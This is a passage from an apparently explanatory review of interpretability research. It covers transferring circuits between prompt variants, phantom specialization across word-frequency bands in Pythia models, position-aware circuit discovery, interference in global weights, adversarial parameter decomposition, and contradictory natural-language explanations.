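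Wu and colleagues also argue that a person can solve each of these tasks with one procedure, so a model that uses several is redundant and, in that sense, less intelligent than it could be. This assumes that the templates pose the same problem, which is doubtful for the agreement sentences. They suggest redefining a task as a collection of prompts for which the model uses the same circuit. Every task would then have a circuit, but finding out which task a prompt belongs to would require tracing the prompt's circuit. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to tell in advance which templates share a circuit.

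Families have a similar weakness. They would be most useful if they predicted the circuit for a new template, but Franco and colleagues clustered circuits they had already traced and do not report a test on a new one. One could easily run this test on GPT-2 small by leaving out a template, choosing the two representatives from the other 14, and checking whether each omitted circuit is closer to the representative with its own name order.

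Predicting which circuit a new sentence will use is harder in the other two models. Pythia-160M's families follow the templates, so they reveal little about a new template, and Gemma 2 2B has no clear families. Even in GPT-2 small, many sentences fit neither the ABBA nor the BABA name order. For example, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses prompts that add "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. The ABBA and BABA families don't indicate which circuit GPT-2 small would use for these prompts.

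Neither study systematically checked whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts. Franco and colleagues compare components and signals but do not report running circuits on other families' prompts, and Wu and colleagues report only the one pair of sentences. Measuring overlap can't replace this test, because circuits with different connections can sometimes perform the same task.

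Rai and colleagues describe a way to run it. Take one circuit found on the target prompts and another found on a different variant of the task, and run both on the same target prompts. The second circuit's shortfall is

shortfall = faithfulness of the target's own circuit − faithfulness of the other circuit

Some shortfall could arise by chance, because the faithfulness estimate for the target's own circuit changes with the sample of prompts used to find it. Rai and colleagues found a median difference of 5.6 percentage points between two such estimates. If the target's own circuit scores 85%, typical sampling noise could explain a score of 82% for the other circuit, but a score of 50% would mean the transfer has failed.

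The test has to run in both directions, because a circuit found on the first variant may work on the second even if the second's circuit fails on the first. The two agreement sentences seem to be an example, though nobody has measured how much their scores would vary by chance.

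## Different circuits that do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran transfer tests in both directions on 75 circuits, keeping the task and prompt format fixed and changing only how common the words were. The circuits differed in structure, yet on average each worked nearly as well on the other conditions' prompts as on its own. They call this mismatch "phantom specialization". This result is a good reason not to infer that circuits with different components perform different computations, although some of the tests are weaker than they first appear.

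### One copying task, four kinds of word

Each prompt is a string of unrelated words: five opening words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the five opening words again. The model should continue with the target. A shortened prompt might be "lamp river coat moss tile lamp river", and the right continuation would be "coat".

The researchers sorted words by how often they occur in The Pile, the text used to train the Pythia family of models. They formed four frequency bands of 703 lowercase words each, with the same mix of word lengths, and took all the words in a prompt from a single band. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to how common the words are. For each condition, they generated three separate sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each set. They did this in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,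 which gave 75 circuits.

The extraction method, ACDC, tests a model's connections one at a time. It replaces the activity on a connection with the activity from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. For each model, the threshold was the same in all five conditions, so it can't explain differences between bands.

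The circuits passed the usual checks. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit from the model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six.

### Overlap between bands

The table compares the average Jaccard index of circuits with their average accuracy on their own condition and on the others.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
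|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also tended to be larger than those for common words. Someone who looked only at structure could conclude that the models copy rare words by a partly different method.

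Most of the difference between circuits appears even when they come from the same band. In the 1.4B model, the distance between two circuits (1 minus their Jaccard index) averages 0.634 for different bands and 0.615 for the same band. Only 21–27% of that model's connections recurred in all three extractions from a band.

### Running one band's circuit on another

Circuits lost only one to three percentage points of accuracy when run on other conditions. Circuits from different extractions of the same band were also interchangeable. Their accuracy on each other's test prompts was 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on their own prompts.

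These averages don't show that circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than the reverse. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, slightly better than those bands' own circuits. Circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on rarer words, about 11 points below the rarer bands' own circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the connections in the common-word ones. When they repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This fits their explanation, but comparing circuits of equal size would be a more direct test.

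The researchers also looked for a core that the conditions share. The connections found in all five conditions reached only 12.4% accuracy in the 1.4B model, compared with 87.9% for its full circuits. A consensus circuit with a threshold of 60%, which keeps connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of this gap in every model above 70M. A threshold of 100% does badly because it discards any connection that even one extraction replaced with an alternative.

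A further test added connections specific to one band to the connections common to all five conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the band the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band.

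The paper describes the added connections as those found in only one condition. However, the resulting accuracies match those of the whole circuits, both on each circuit's own band and on the others, so the researchers probably added everything in each circuit outside the common core. If so, the test confirms that whole circuits transfer but doesn't isolate the connections unique to one band. Between 87% and 93% of those connections appeared in only one of the three extractions for their band, which is separate evidence that they matter little.

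A small advantage for a circuit's own band remained, 1.6 to 2.9 points depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect it comes from filling the deleted connections with corrupted activity, because it disappears when they use zeros instead. But zeros reduce the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, so an advantage would be hard to detect there. With average activity, the advantage in those models grew to about 5–7 points, though it varied too much to be statistically significant. A small real difference between bands is still possible.

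### Swapping activity between prompts

The third test uses the full model instead of circuits. The researchers take a prompt with rare words and a prompt with common words, with different targets. They run the model on the first prompt, save the residual stream at the last token after some layer, and insert it at the same place while the model runs on the second prompt. If the model now outputs the first prompt's target, the remaining layers can use information from one band as readily as from the other.

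In the four larger models, the swap worked at least 94% of the time at the best layer. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points.

For the 70M, 160M and 410M models, though, the best layer was the last one. The model's scores for the next token depend only on the vector that the researchers swapped there, so the output had to follow it. The results for the 1B and 1.4B models are more informative because two layers remained after the swap. Even there, the residual stream may already have contained the answer. If so, a successful swap means that the last two layers process answers from both bands the same way, but the model could still have computed those answers in different ways. Swaps after the first three layers never transferred the target.

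The researchers did find one difference in processing. When they converted the residual stream into a next-token prediction after every layer, the prediction settled 61–72% of the way through the model for common words and 78–90% for rare ones. They don't know why rare words take longer. The extracted circuits showed nearly the same delay as the full models, so common and rare words can differ in timing without using different circuits.

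### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

To test a circuit, a researcher has to decide what counts as part of it. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 40 later components, and the extracted circuit includes only one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation preserves the head's normal activity on that connection and replaces it on the other 39. Source-level evaluation preserves it on all 40, because the head is the source of at least one connection in the circuit.

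In the 1.4B model, the core common to all five conditions has an accuracy of 12.4% at the edge level and 97.4% at the source level, a gap of 85 points. In the 70M model, the gap is 22 points. The core's selected connections are too few to do the task in the larger models, and the inflation would usually be smaller for a complete circuit.

Source-level evaluation also cannot distinguish between circuits that use the same heads but different connections between them, so such circuits always seem interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies evaluate this way and recommend treating source-level scores as an upper bound.

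### Two rules in one network

Finding no difference means little if the tests would miss a real one, so the researchers checked the tests on the small transformers described earlier. These either copy a token from the text or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue.

They trained ten of these networks, and seven learned both rules. In six of the seven, the rules relied on separate parts of the network. In one network, for example, ablating attention heads reduced accuracy on the copying rule from 100% to 0% but left accuracy on the memorised rule at 100%. Ablating MLP blocks reduced accuracy on the memorised rule to 20% and left copying at 99%. The researchers then extracted and compared circuits for these six networks as they had for the Pythia models.

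The comparison distinguished the two rules in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211 and averaged 57.7% accuracy on each other's prompts. Components specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The control makes the word-frequency result much more convincing, but the control is an easy case. The researchers excluded the seventh network because its memorised rule also used attention, and a real difference would be hardest to detect in networks with this kind of partial overlap. A pretrained model may well be closer to the seventh network than to the other six.

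The main experiment could reliably detect only own-band advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for the whole prompt, so it can't show whether two bands use the same connection at different token positions. A check with attribution scores found small but consistent differences of this kind, and nobody has tested whether they affect the output. The experiment also didn't examine features inside components, so it could have missed a head that carries different information for rare and common words.

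### Why extraction finds different circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues think the main cause is that several connections can do the same job and ACDC has to choose among them. ACDC prunes greedily, meaning it never revisits a deletion. Suppose either of two connections, a and b, is enough, and the threshold is 0.010. On common words, removing a changes the output by 0.009, so ACDC deletes it. Removing b would now break the circuit, so b stays. On rare words, removing a changes the output by 0.011, so ACDC keeps it and later deletes b as redundant. The difference of 0.002 produces two circuits with no connection in common.

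If this is right, the connections that vary between bands should be close to the threshold. The researchers checked this with EAP-IG, which scores connections differently. It ranked 59–84% of the connections unique to one condition too low to enter a circuit of the same size, compared with 20–32% of the connections found in all five conditions.

The models probably don't contain several complete copying circuits, because removing any one of the 75 left accuracy at or near zero. The alternative circuits are more likely to be different routes between parts that every circuit needs. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider it unproven that the models have several independent pathways. Some of the variation may come from noise in the extraction, and some from several small circuits being equally valid, as in the XOR networks.

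Other heads can make up for an ablated one, as they did in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues named this backup behaviour the Hydra effect in 2023. Because of it, ACDC could delete a connection the intact model relies on and keep a backup that normally does little. Transfer tests can't rule this out, since they also run the circuit with most of the model ablated. They show that two circuits can do the same work, but not that the intact model uses both.

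### When a borrowed circuit works too well

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates another way a transfer test can mislead. The researchers ran the original indirect object circuit on prompts that also repeat Mary's name, such as the earlier ones that add "Mary was happy". A procedure that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output, but GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above the other name about 89% of the time.

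The original circuit did better on these prompts than the model it was supposed to explain. The table gives the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The ablation determined which name the circuit suppressed. In the original prompts, only John's name occurs twice, so the circuit's duplicate token heads receive input only from the second "John". To test the circuit, researchers replace the activity on all other connections with averages, including those that would carry information about the second "Mary". The heads therefore can't detect that Mary's name is repeated, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time.

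When the researchers extracted new circuits for the longer prompts, they found the same 26 heads as in the original circuit, with ten extra connections for each additional "Mary". The new circuits share 92% and 85% of their connections with the original. Adding the missing connections made the circuits worse at the task but closer to the model.

A transfer test should therefore compare a borrowed circuit with both the right answer and the model's performance. This problem is less serious in the copying experiment, because the four larger Pythia models already answer at least 93% of prompts correctly and a circuit can't exceed that by much.

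### Instructions and examples

A model can also use the same components to different degrees on two prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. Tokyo is the correct completion of both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", but these prompts differ much more than two templates of the indirect object task do.

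The researchers translated the output of each attention head into the words it most resembles. On both of these prompts, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words like "cities", which describe the task and not the answer. The researchers call such heads lexical task heads. The two styles of prompt shared 73% of these heads on average over 17 tasks. The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words fits the task on at least a tenth of the prompts.

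Patching gives better evidence that the heads do the same work. The researchers averaged the heads' activity over prompts of one style, scaled it up, and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activity from instruction prompts and from example prompts improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

The heads were also more active on prompts the model answered correctly. Strengthening them on failed prompts corrected some of the answers, so part of the model's sensitivity to wording seems to come from how strongly a prompt activates heads that both styles use. But the heads account for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues also note that function vectors, another way models represent tasks, rely on mostly different heads for instructions and examples.

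### How far this applies to wording

The copying experiment shows that circuits can differ without a matching difference in function, but not how often this is true of other differences between circuits. The prompt families found in other studies may still be real. A real difference between bands was unlikely from the start in this experiment, because it changed which words appeared but kept the pattern the same, and the Pythia models may have only one way to copy. When the researchers put the target before the repeated words instead of after them, the 160M model never got the answer right, and in 94% of cases it still copied the word that had followed them.

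In the closest test to a change of wording, the researchers removed the ten distractors from the prompts for the 160M model. The circuits for the long prompts (with distractors) and the short prompts (without) had a Jaccard index of 0.54. The long-prompt circuit scored 88.9% on short prompts, better than the short-prompt circuit's 82.7%. On long prompts, the short-prompt circuit scored 80.4%, 12 points below the long-prompt circuit's 92.4%.

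Even a successful transfer in both directions between the ABBA and BABA name orders in GPT-2 small wouldn't settle whether the model handles them in the same way. The two families seem to send different signals to the same name mover head, and a circuit defined by its connections can transfer even when the signals on those connections differ. A researcher would also have to swap the signals between the two name orders. A real difference is more plausible from the start for the subject–verb agreement sentences, because they don't all require the same steps.

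## Building one account of the model from many inputs

Transfer tests can show that two circuits perform the same function, but each prompt or family of prompts still has its own explanation. Predicting what a model will do on other prompts requires an account that covers those prompts too. Researchers have tried to build one either by pooling the explanations of many inputs or by dividing the model once into parts that can explain every input. Pooling works well when the inputs are alike, but it can hide inputs that differ from the rest. A single set of parts is harder to find, and even a good set may not be the only one.

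### When scores cancel

The usual way to pool is to average attribution scores over many prompts. Scores can be positive or negative, so a connection that helps the right answer on half the prompts and hurts it on the other half can end up with an average near zero. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that the same thing can happen within a single prompt, because automatic methods often add up a connection's scores over all token positions. They give an example with two positions:

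| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Connection B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Connection C | −10 | 12 | 2 |

Connection A has by far the largest effects, but it ranks last by total. Summing absolute values would prevent this, though smaller effects at many positions could still outrank a larger effect at one. For example, a connection that scores 1.5 at both positions has a total of 3, while one that scores 2 and 0 has a total of 2.

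Haklay and colleagues measured the cancellation for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They ranked the connections twice, once by adding scores across positions, which lets them cancel, and once by adding their absolute values. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Rankings made the same way from different subsets of the prompts disagreed on only 3.9%. If a method adds up scores over positions, a circuit for a single prompt can therefore miss important connections too.

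### Aligning prompts with a schema

Scoring each position separately avoids both problems, but averaging the scores over prompts makes sense only if a given position plays the same role in every prompt. One dataset meets this condition because all its prompts follow the pattern "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". On that dataset, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones and had orders of magnitude fewer connections. The condition fails if one prompt replaces "war" with "Black Plague", because all the later words move to the right.

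Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that covers the whole prompt. "War" and "Black Plague" both get the label "subject", whatever their length. They score each connection at the level of tokens, add up the scores that belong to the same spans, and average the sums over all prompts. They build one circuit from these averages. To test it on a prompt, they translate the spans back into that prompt's tokens.

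In tests on two models and three tasks, these circuits gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than circuits that ignore position. Schemas that a language model wrote and applied did about as well as those from people.

Even with a schema, scores can still cancel within a span or between prompts. The spans must also come in the same order each time, which is awkward for the indirect object task. The first name is the right answer in ABBA prompts but the wrong answer in BABA prompts. If the labels are "first name" and "second name", the average mixes scores for the right name in one order with scores for the wrong name in the other. If the labels are "indirect object" and "subject", the two kinds of prompt need different schemas, which would work, but the researcher has to know in advance that name order matters.

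### Grouping features across prompts

Attribution graphs are hard to combine because similar prompts can activate different narrow features, as the twelve "during" prompts showed. Researchers usually group these features by hand.

Probe prompting automates the grouping. It records the activity of one graph's influential features on extra prompts that mention the relevant concepts in varying contexts, then groups the features that respond in similar ways. For a graph about the capital of Texas, for example, features that respond to "Texas" in any sentence might form one group, and features that promote the output "Austin" might form another.

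These groups are based on evidence from more than one prompt, so they are less arbitrary than groups formed by eye. But they depend on the choice of probes. Two features can respond alike to every probe and still differ on an untested prompt, and a graph that shows only groups would hide that difference.

### What a good average can hide

A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.2 on half the prompts and 1.8 on the other half has an average of 1, the ideal score, although it is far off on every prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders noted in 2024 that a circuit can be faithful over a whole dataset while its scores on single prompts vary widely. In the same year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of the circuits, including the one for indirect objects, behaved differently from the model even on some ordinary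 prompts from their own tasks.

Wu and colleagues argue that averaging isn't the main cause, even though average scores will suit some prompts better than others. They found a separate circuit of about 800 connections for each prompt in one subject–verb agreement template, so that no prompt could influence another's circuit. Unfaithfulness, the distance between the faithfulness ratio and 1, was low for most prompts but reached about 20 for one.

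They trace such extremes to the near-zero denominators mentioned earlier, since the ratio divides the circuit's effect on the preference for the right answer by the full model's. Two made-up prompts illustrate the problem:

| | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Absolute gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4 |

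The circuit is slightly closer to the model on the second prompt, yet its unfaithfulness there is 40 times as high.

The real data follow this pattern. Prompts with small full effects tended to have high unfaithfulness, while the absolute gap tended to be larger on prompts with large effects. These trends held up well when Wu and colleagues checked them in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on every template of three tasks.

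A circuit of fixed size also captures a smaller share of a weak effect. When the full effect is larger, the most important connections score much higher, but the scores of the many minor ones hardly change. Suppose two connections score 40 and 30 on one prompt, and ten others score 1 each. A circuit of the top two holds 70 of the 80 points, or 88%. On a prompt with a weaker effect, the top two might score 4 and 3 while the others still score 1, and the same circuit would hold only 7 of 17 points, or 41%. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling.

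An extreme ratio on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has missed something important. The ratio is more useful for following one prompt as its circuit grows than for comparing prompts. But a small denominator can't explain the failures Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because they compared the output probabilities of circuit and model directly, without dividing by the full effect. A small gap can also matter when the model scores two answers almost equally. If the scores differ by 0.01, a gap of 0.04 between circuit and model is enough to reverse their order. Anyone relying on a pooled circuit should look at the largest absolute gaps, and the prompts that produce them, as well as the average.

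### Weights that hold for every prompt

Instead of pooling explanations of single inputs, a researcher could start with something that is the same for all inputs. Attribution graphs are valid only near one prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, but the weight of the direct path between two transcoder features is the same for every input. This weight is the dot product of the direction one feature writes and the direction the other reads.

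Ameisen and colleagues call these global weights. In principle, one could read them like a wiring diagram without choosing a prompt, and the researchers used them to work out how a model adds small numbers. But they found that interference often makes the weights harder to interpret than the graphs.

Interference arises because a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles. If three unrelated features were represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two would be −0.5, so the features would seem to inhibit one another. This does no harm if the features are never active together, but the weights alone don't show whether they are.

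*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports interference in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it has little effect because other paths usually outweigh it.

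Attention makes the weights even harder to interpret. One feature in the same model is active on line breaks in computer code. Whether it is active depends on attention to earlier code and on negative direct weights, which suppress it on other kinds of blank space. Its largest positive weights, however, come from token positions, so someone looking only at the weights could conclude that it tracks how far into the text a token is. Position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two effects add up to a roughly constant amount. A path through an attention head also has no single weight that applies to every prompt, because its strength depends on the attention pattern.

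One remedy is to rank weights by their effect on real text. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight affects the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, from about 3.3. But nearly half of a random sample of weights improved predictions on average. The model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million weights when written out as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, so a full account would still involve tens of millions of weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that progress will come from a better choice of features rather than a better ranking.

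Ranking weights by average effect also brings back the main weakness of pooling. A weight that matters a lot in one rare situation may have a tiny average effect, and so be among the first removed.

### Dividing the model's own weights

A transcoder imitates the model with a differently built network, which may not work the way the model does. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the model's own weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), developed largely at the interpretability company Goodfire. VPD builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which tested the parts of its decomposition only with random ablations.

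VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each part reads one direction, v, and writes along one direction, u. The remainder makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

Any matrix can be divided into parts in many ways. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged could be divided into a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. It could also be divided into a part that outputs the average of the two numbers in both places, and a part that adds half their difference in the first place and subtracts it in the second. If only one of the two numbers is nonzero on each input, the first division needs one part per input, while the second needs both. VPD favours parts that are needed as rarely as possible, so it favours the first division.

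To decide which parts an input needs, an auxiliary network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. VPD then runs the model with each part multiplied by a strength

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. A part with an importance of 0 can have any strength, including 0. Ideally, the output would stay the same for every combination of strengths.

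There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses a sample. Some values of r are random, and others come from an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the strengths that change the output most. Training adjusts the parts and the importance network together to keep the output close to the original, while penalties push importance values down and discourage parts that are important on many inputs.

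This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose the output is 1 and two of the parts contribute +3 and −3 to it. Removing both leaves the output at 1, so both could count as unimportant under the weaker test. But removing only the first gives −2, and removing only the second gives 4, so VPD has to count both as important.

The stricter test should allow explanations of different inputs to be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with one made-up part for each training input, built to give the right output on that input alone. Each explanation would be perfect, but together they would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model. VPD excludes this decomposition because switching on the parts made for other inputs would ruin the output. For the same reason, if one set of parts explains input 1 and another explains input 2, both sets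 together should still give the right output on either input.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed VPD up to 38,912 parts for the model's 24 weight matrices, and it used about 10,000. On average, 205 parts had some importance at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. The last column shows when in its original training the model predicted equally well.

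| Parts switched on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The model does better with the other parts at random strengths than without them, so the "unimportant" parts still contribute something.

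VPD also seems to avoid the feature splitting found in transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, VPD used about the same number each time.

For some parts, the weights also suggest when the part matters, a condition that local explanations leave out. One part in an attention layer responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", but it is usually unimportant after "she" or "they" and important after "it" or "there". This is probably because the part affects attention by pairing with other parts, and those it pairs with most strongly respond to "it" and "there". The researchers could read this pairing from the weights and then check it on prompts. The pairing isn't a precise grammatical rule, since the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

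Editing a part tests whether it does the same job everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one part's output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked with few side effects, although conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. They chose emoticons because the model had a few parts devoted to them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

They also traced two prompts that differ in one word. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and after "The prince lost" it gives "his" 0.512. For each prompt, they searched for the parts needed for that one prediction, with and without an adversary:

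| | With adversary | Without adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for "her" | 150 | 6 |
| Parts for "his" | 160 | 6 |
| Shared parts | 95 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | 0.44 | 0 |

The larger explanations of the two sentences overlap substantially. Both include parts that respond to "lost" and help predict a pronoun, but only the princess explanation includes the parts that carry the information "female". Someone who saw only the six-part explanations might conclude that the model handles the two sentences in entirely different ways.

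The six parts for "her" are enough to raise its probability to 0.895, well above the probability the model itself gives. But when an adversary sets the strengths of all the other parts, the probability falls below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the small explanation omits parts that hold back competing predictions. They expect the same problem in other methods that look for a small sufficient set of parts without using an adversary, which would include much of the work on circuits.

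The larger explanations also have limits. Under adversarial ablation, the 150 parts give "her" a probability of 0.443, so the explanation is still incomplete. The connections between parts are gradient-based estimates for one prompt and can change on another, even though the parts stay the same.

The decomposition as a whole is also less robust than Bushnaq and colleagues would like. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, to measure how far an adversary could move the model's output probabilities by changing only unimportant parts. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the output bore little resemblance to the original.

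Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 500 unused parts each add 0.01 to a score and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the score by 5. To limit this, VPD's evaluation makes the adversary choose one set of strengths for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tailor them to each input. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is needed before explanations can be safely combined. One direct test would be to run the 215 parts from the princess and prince explanations together on both prompts.

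### Does the criterion pick out one explanation?

VPD rules out many spurious explanations, but it may still leave more than one. The redundant network y = min(1, a + b), with a and b both equal to 1, is a simple test. The following check is an original calculation from the published formulas, not a result from the VPD paper. It assumes that a and b come from different layers, so no single rank-one part can contain both.

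With strengths mₐ and m_b, the output is min(1, mₐ + m_b). The adversary lowers the output most by setting each strength to its minimum, which is the part's importance, gₐ or g_b. The output therefore stays at 1 under every allowed ablation if gₐ + g_b is at least 1. Among the pairs of importance values that meet this condition, VPD's training objective favours the one with the smallest penalty, gₐᵖ + g_bᵖ. Bushnaq and colleagues lower p gradually from 2 to 0.4 during training, because the penalty is easier to optimise when p is higher and comes closer to counting parts when p is lower.

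| Importance of a and b | Output always stays at 1? | Penalty at p = 2 | Penalty at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| ½ and ½ | Yes | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 |

The criterion excludes the empty explanation, and by the end of training it also disfavours {a, b}, but it leaves {a} and {b} exactly tied. Early in training the penalty favours equal importance, and once p falls below 1 it favours one part or the other, so the choice between them could depend on small accidents such as the random starting values.

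The penalty on frequently used parts can break the tie unhelpfully, by favoring different explanations for inputs that the network treats identically. For each part, the penalty is n × log₂(1 + n), divided by the number of inputs, where n is the number of inputs on which the part has an importance of 1. Before the division, the total penalty for four inputs like this one is 4 × log₂5, or 9.3, if all four are explained by a, and 2 × 2 × log₂3, or 6.3, if two are explained by a and two by b. The importance network can therefore lower the penalty by varying its explanations if it can distinguish the inputs by some irrelevant detail. Whether this happens in a language model is unknown.

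The two explanations are compatible. Each correctly implies that the other's part can be weakened or removed as long as its own part stays, and {a} and {b} together give the right output on all four inputs. Combining the lists of unimportant parts is risky, because a and b are each unimportant in one of the explanations, but removing both changes the output to 0.

### Agreement between training runs

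Bushnaq and colleagues did measure whether VPD finds the same parts when they repeat the training with a different random seed. They matched each part from one run with the most similar part from the other and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means identical directions:

| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
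| VPD, whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole parts before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained to match each layer's activity | 0.81 |

The runs agree far more than untrained parts do, but they don't converge on the same set. The score for whole parts is strict because it multiplies the similarities of the two directions that make up each rank-one part, so two parts that score 0.7 on both directions score only 0.49 as a whole. Even so, transcoders trained the usual way, layer by layer, agreed much better across runs.

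Higher agreement doesn't make the transcoders more faithful to the model, since a method can make the same mistake in every run. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much these numbers matter, and think a network may have many equally good decompositions. The measurement also compares only the parts, not the explanations of particular prompts that researchers would build from them. Two runs could divide the weights differently and still lead to the same predictions about a prompt. Since every part is a piece of the model's actual weights, a researcher could test this by removing the parts labeled unimportant in one run and checking whether the output changes, then repeating this for the other run.

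## Contradictions between explanations written as text

Two circuits that share no components may both be correct, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether they conflict. Explanations in ordinary language can contradict each other, as "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" do. These conflicts are easier to spot, but it is often unclear whether they are about the input, the world or the network.

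### When a model explains itself

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) studied a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another and generates a written reason. In one example, the first sentence was "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair". The network classified "A guy is outside in the snow" as following from it, with the reason "Snowboarding is done outside." It classified "The guy is outside" as contradicting it, with the reason "Snowboarding is not done outside."

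To find such pairs, the researchers wrote opposing versions of each explanation, for example by deleting the word "not". A second network, trained to work backwards from explanations to inputs, proposed inputs likely to produce those opposing versions. The researchers gave these inputs to the first network and counted a contradiction only if its new explanation matched an opposing version word for word. Starting from 9,824 test items, they found 540 distinct contradictory pairs, and they estimate that about 443 came from realistic inputs. The true number is probably higher, because exact matching misses contradictions that are worded differently. However, these inputs came from a deliberate search, and three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed.

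A contradiction doesn't show which explanation is wrong, or even that either one misdescribes the network. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about the same photograph, justifying one answer with "because there is a dog in the image" and the other by stating that there is no dog. One of these statements is false about the photograph. But the model may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both explanations would then describe the model's processing correctly, and the error would be in its perception of the photograph.

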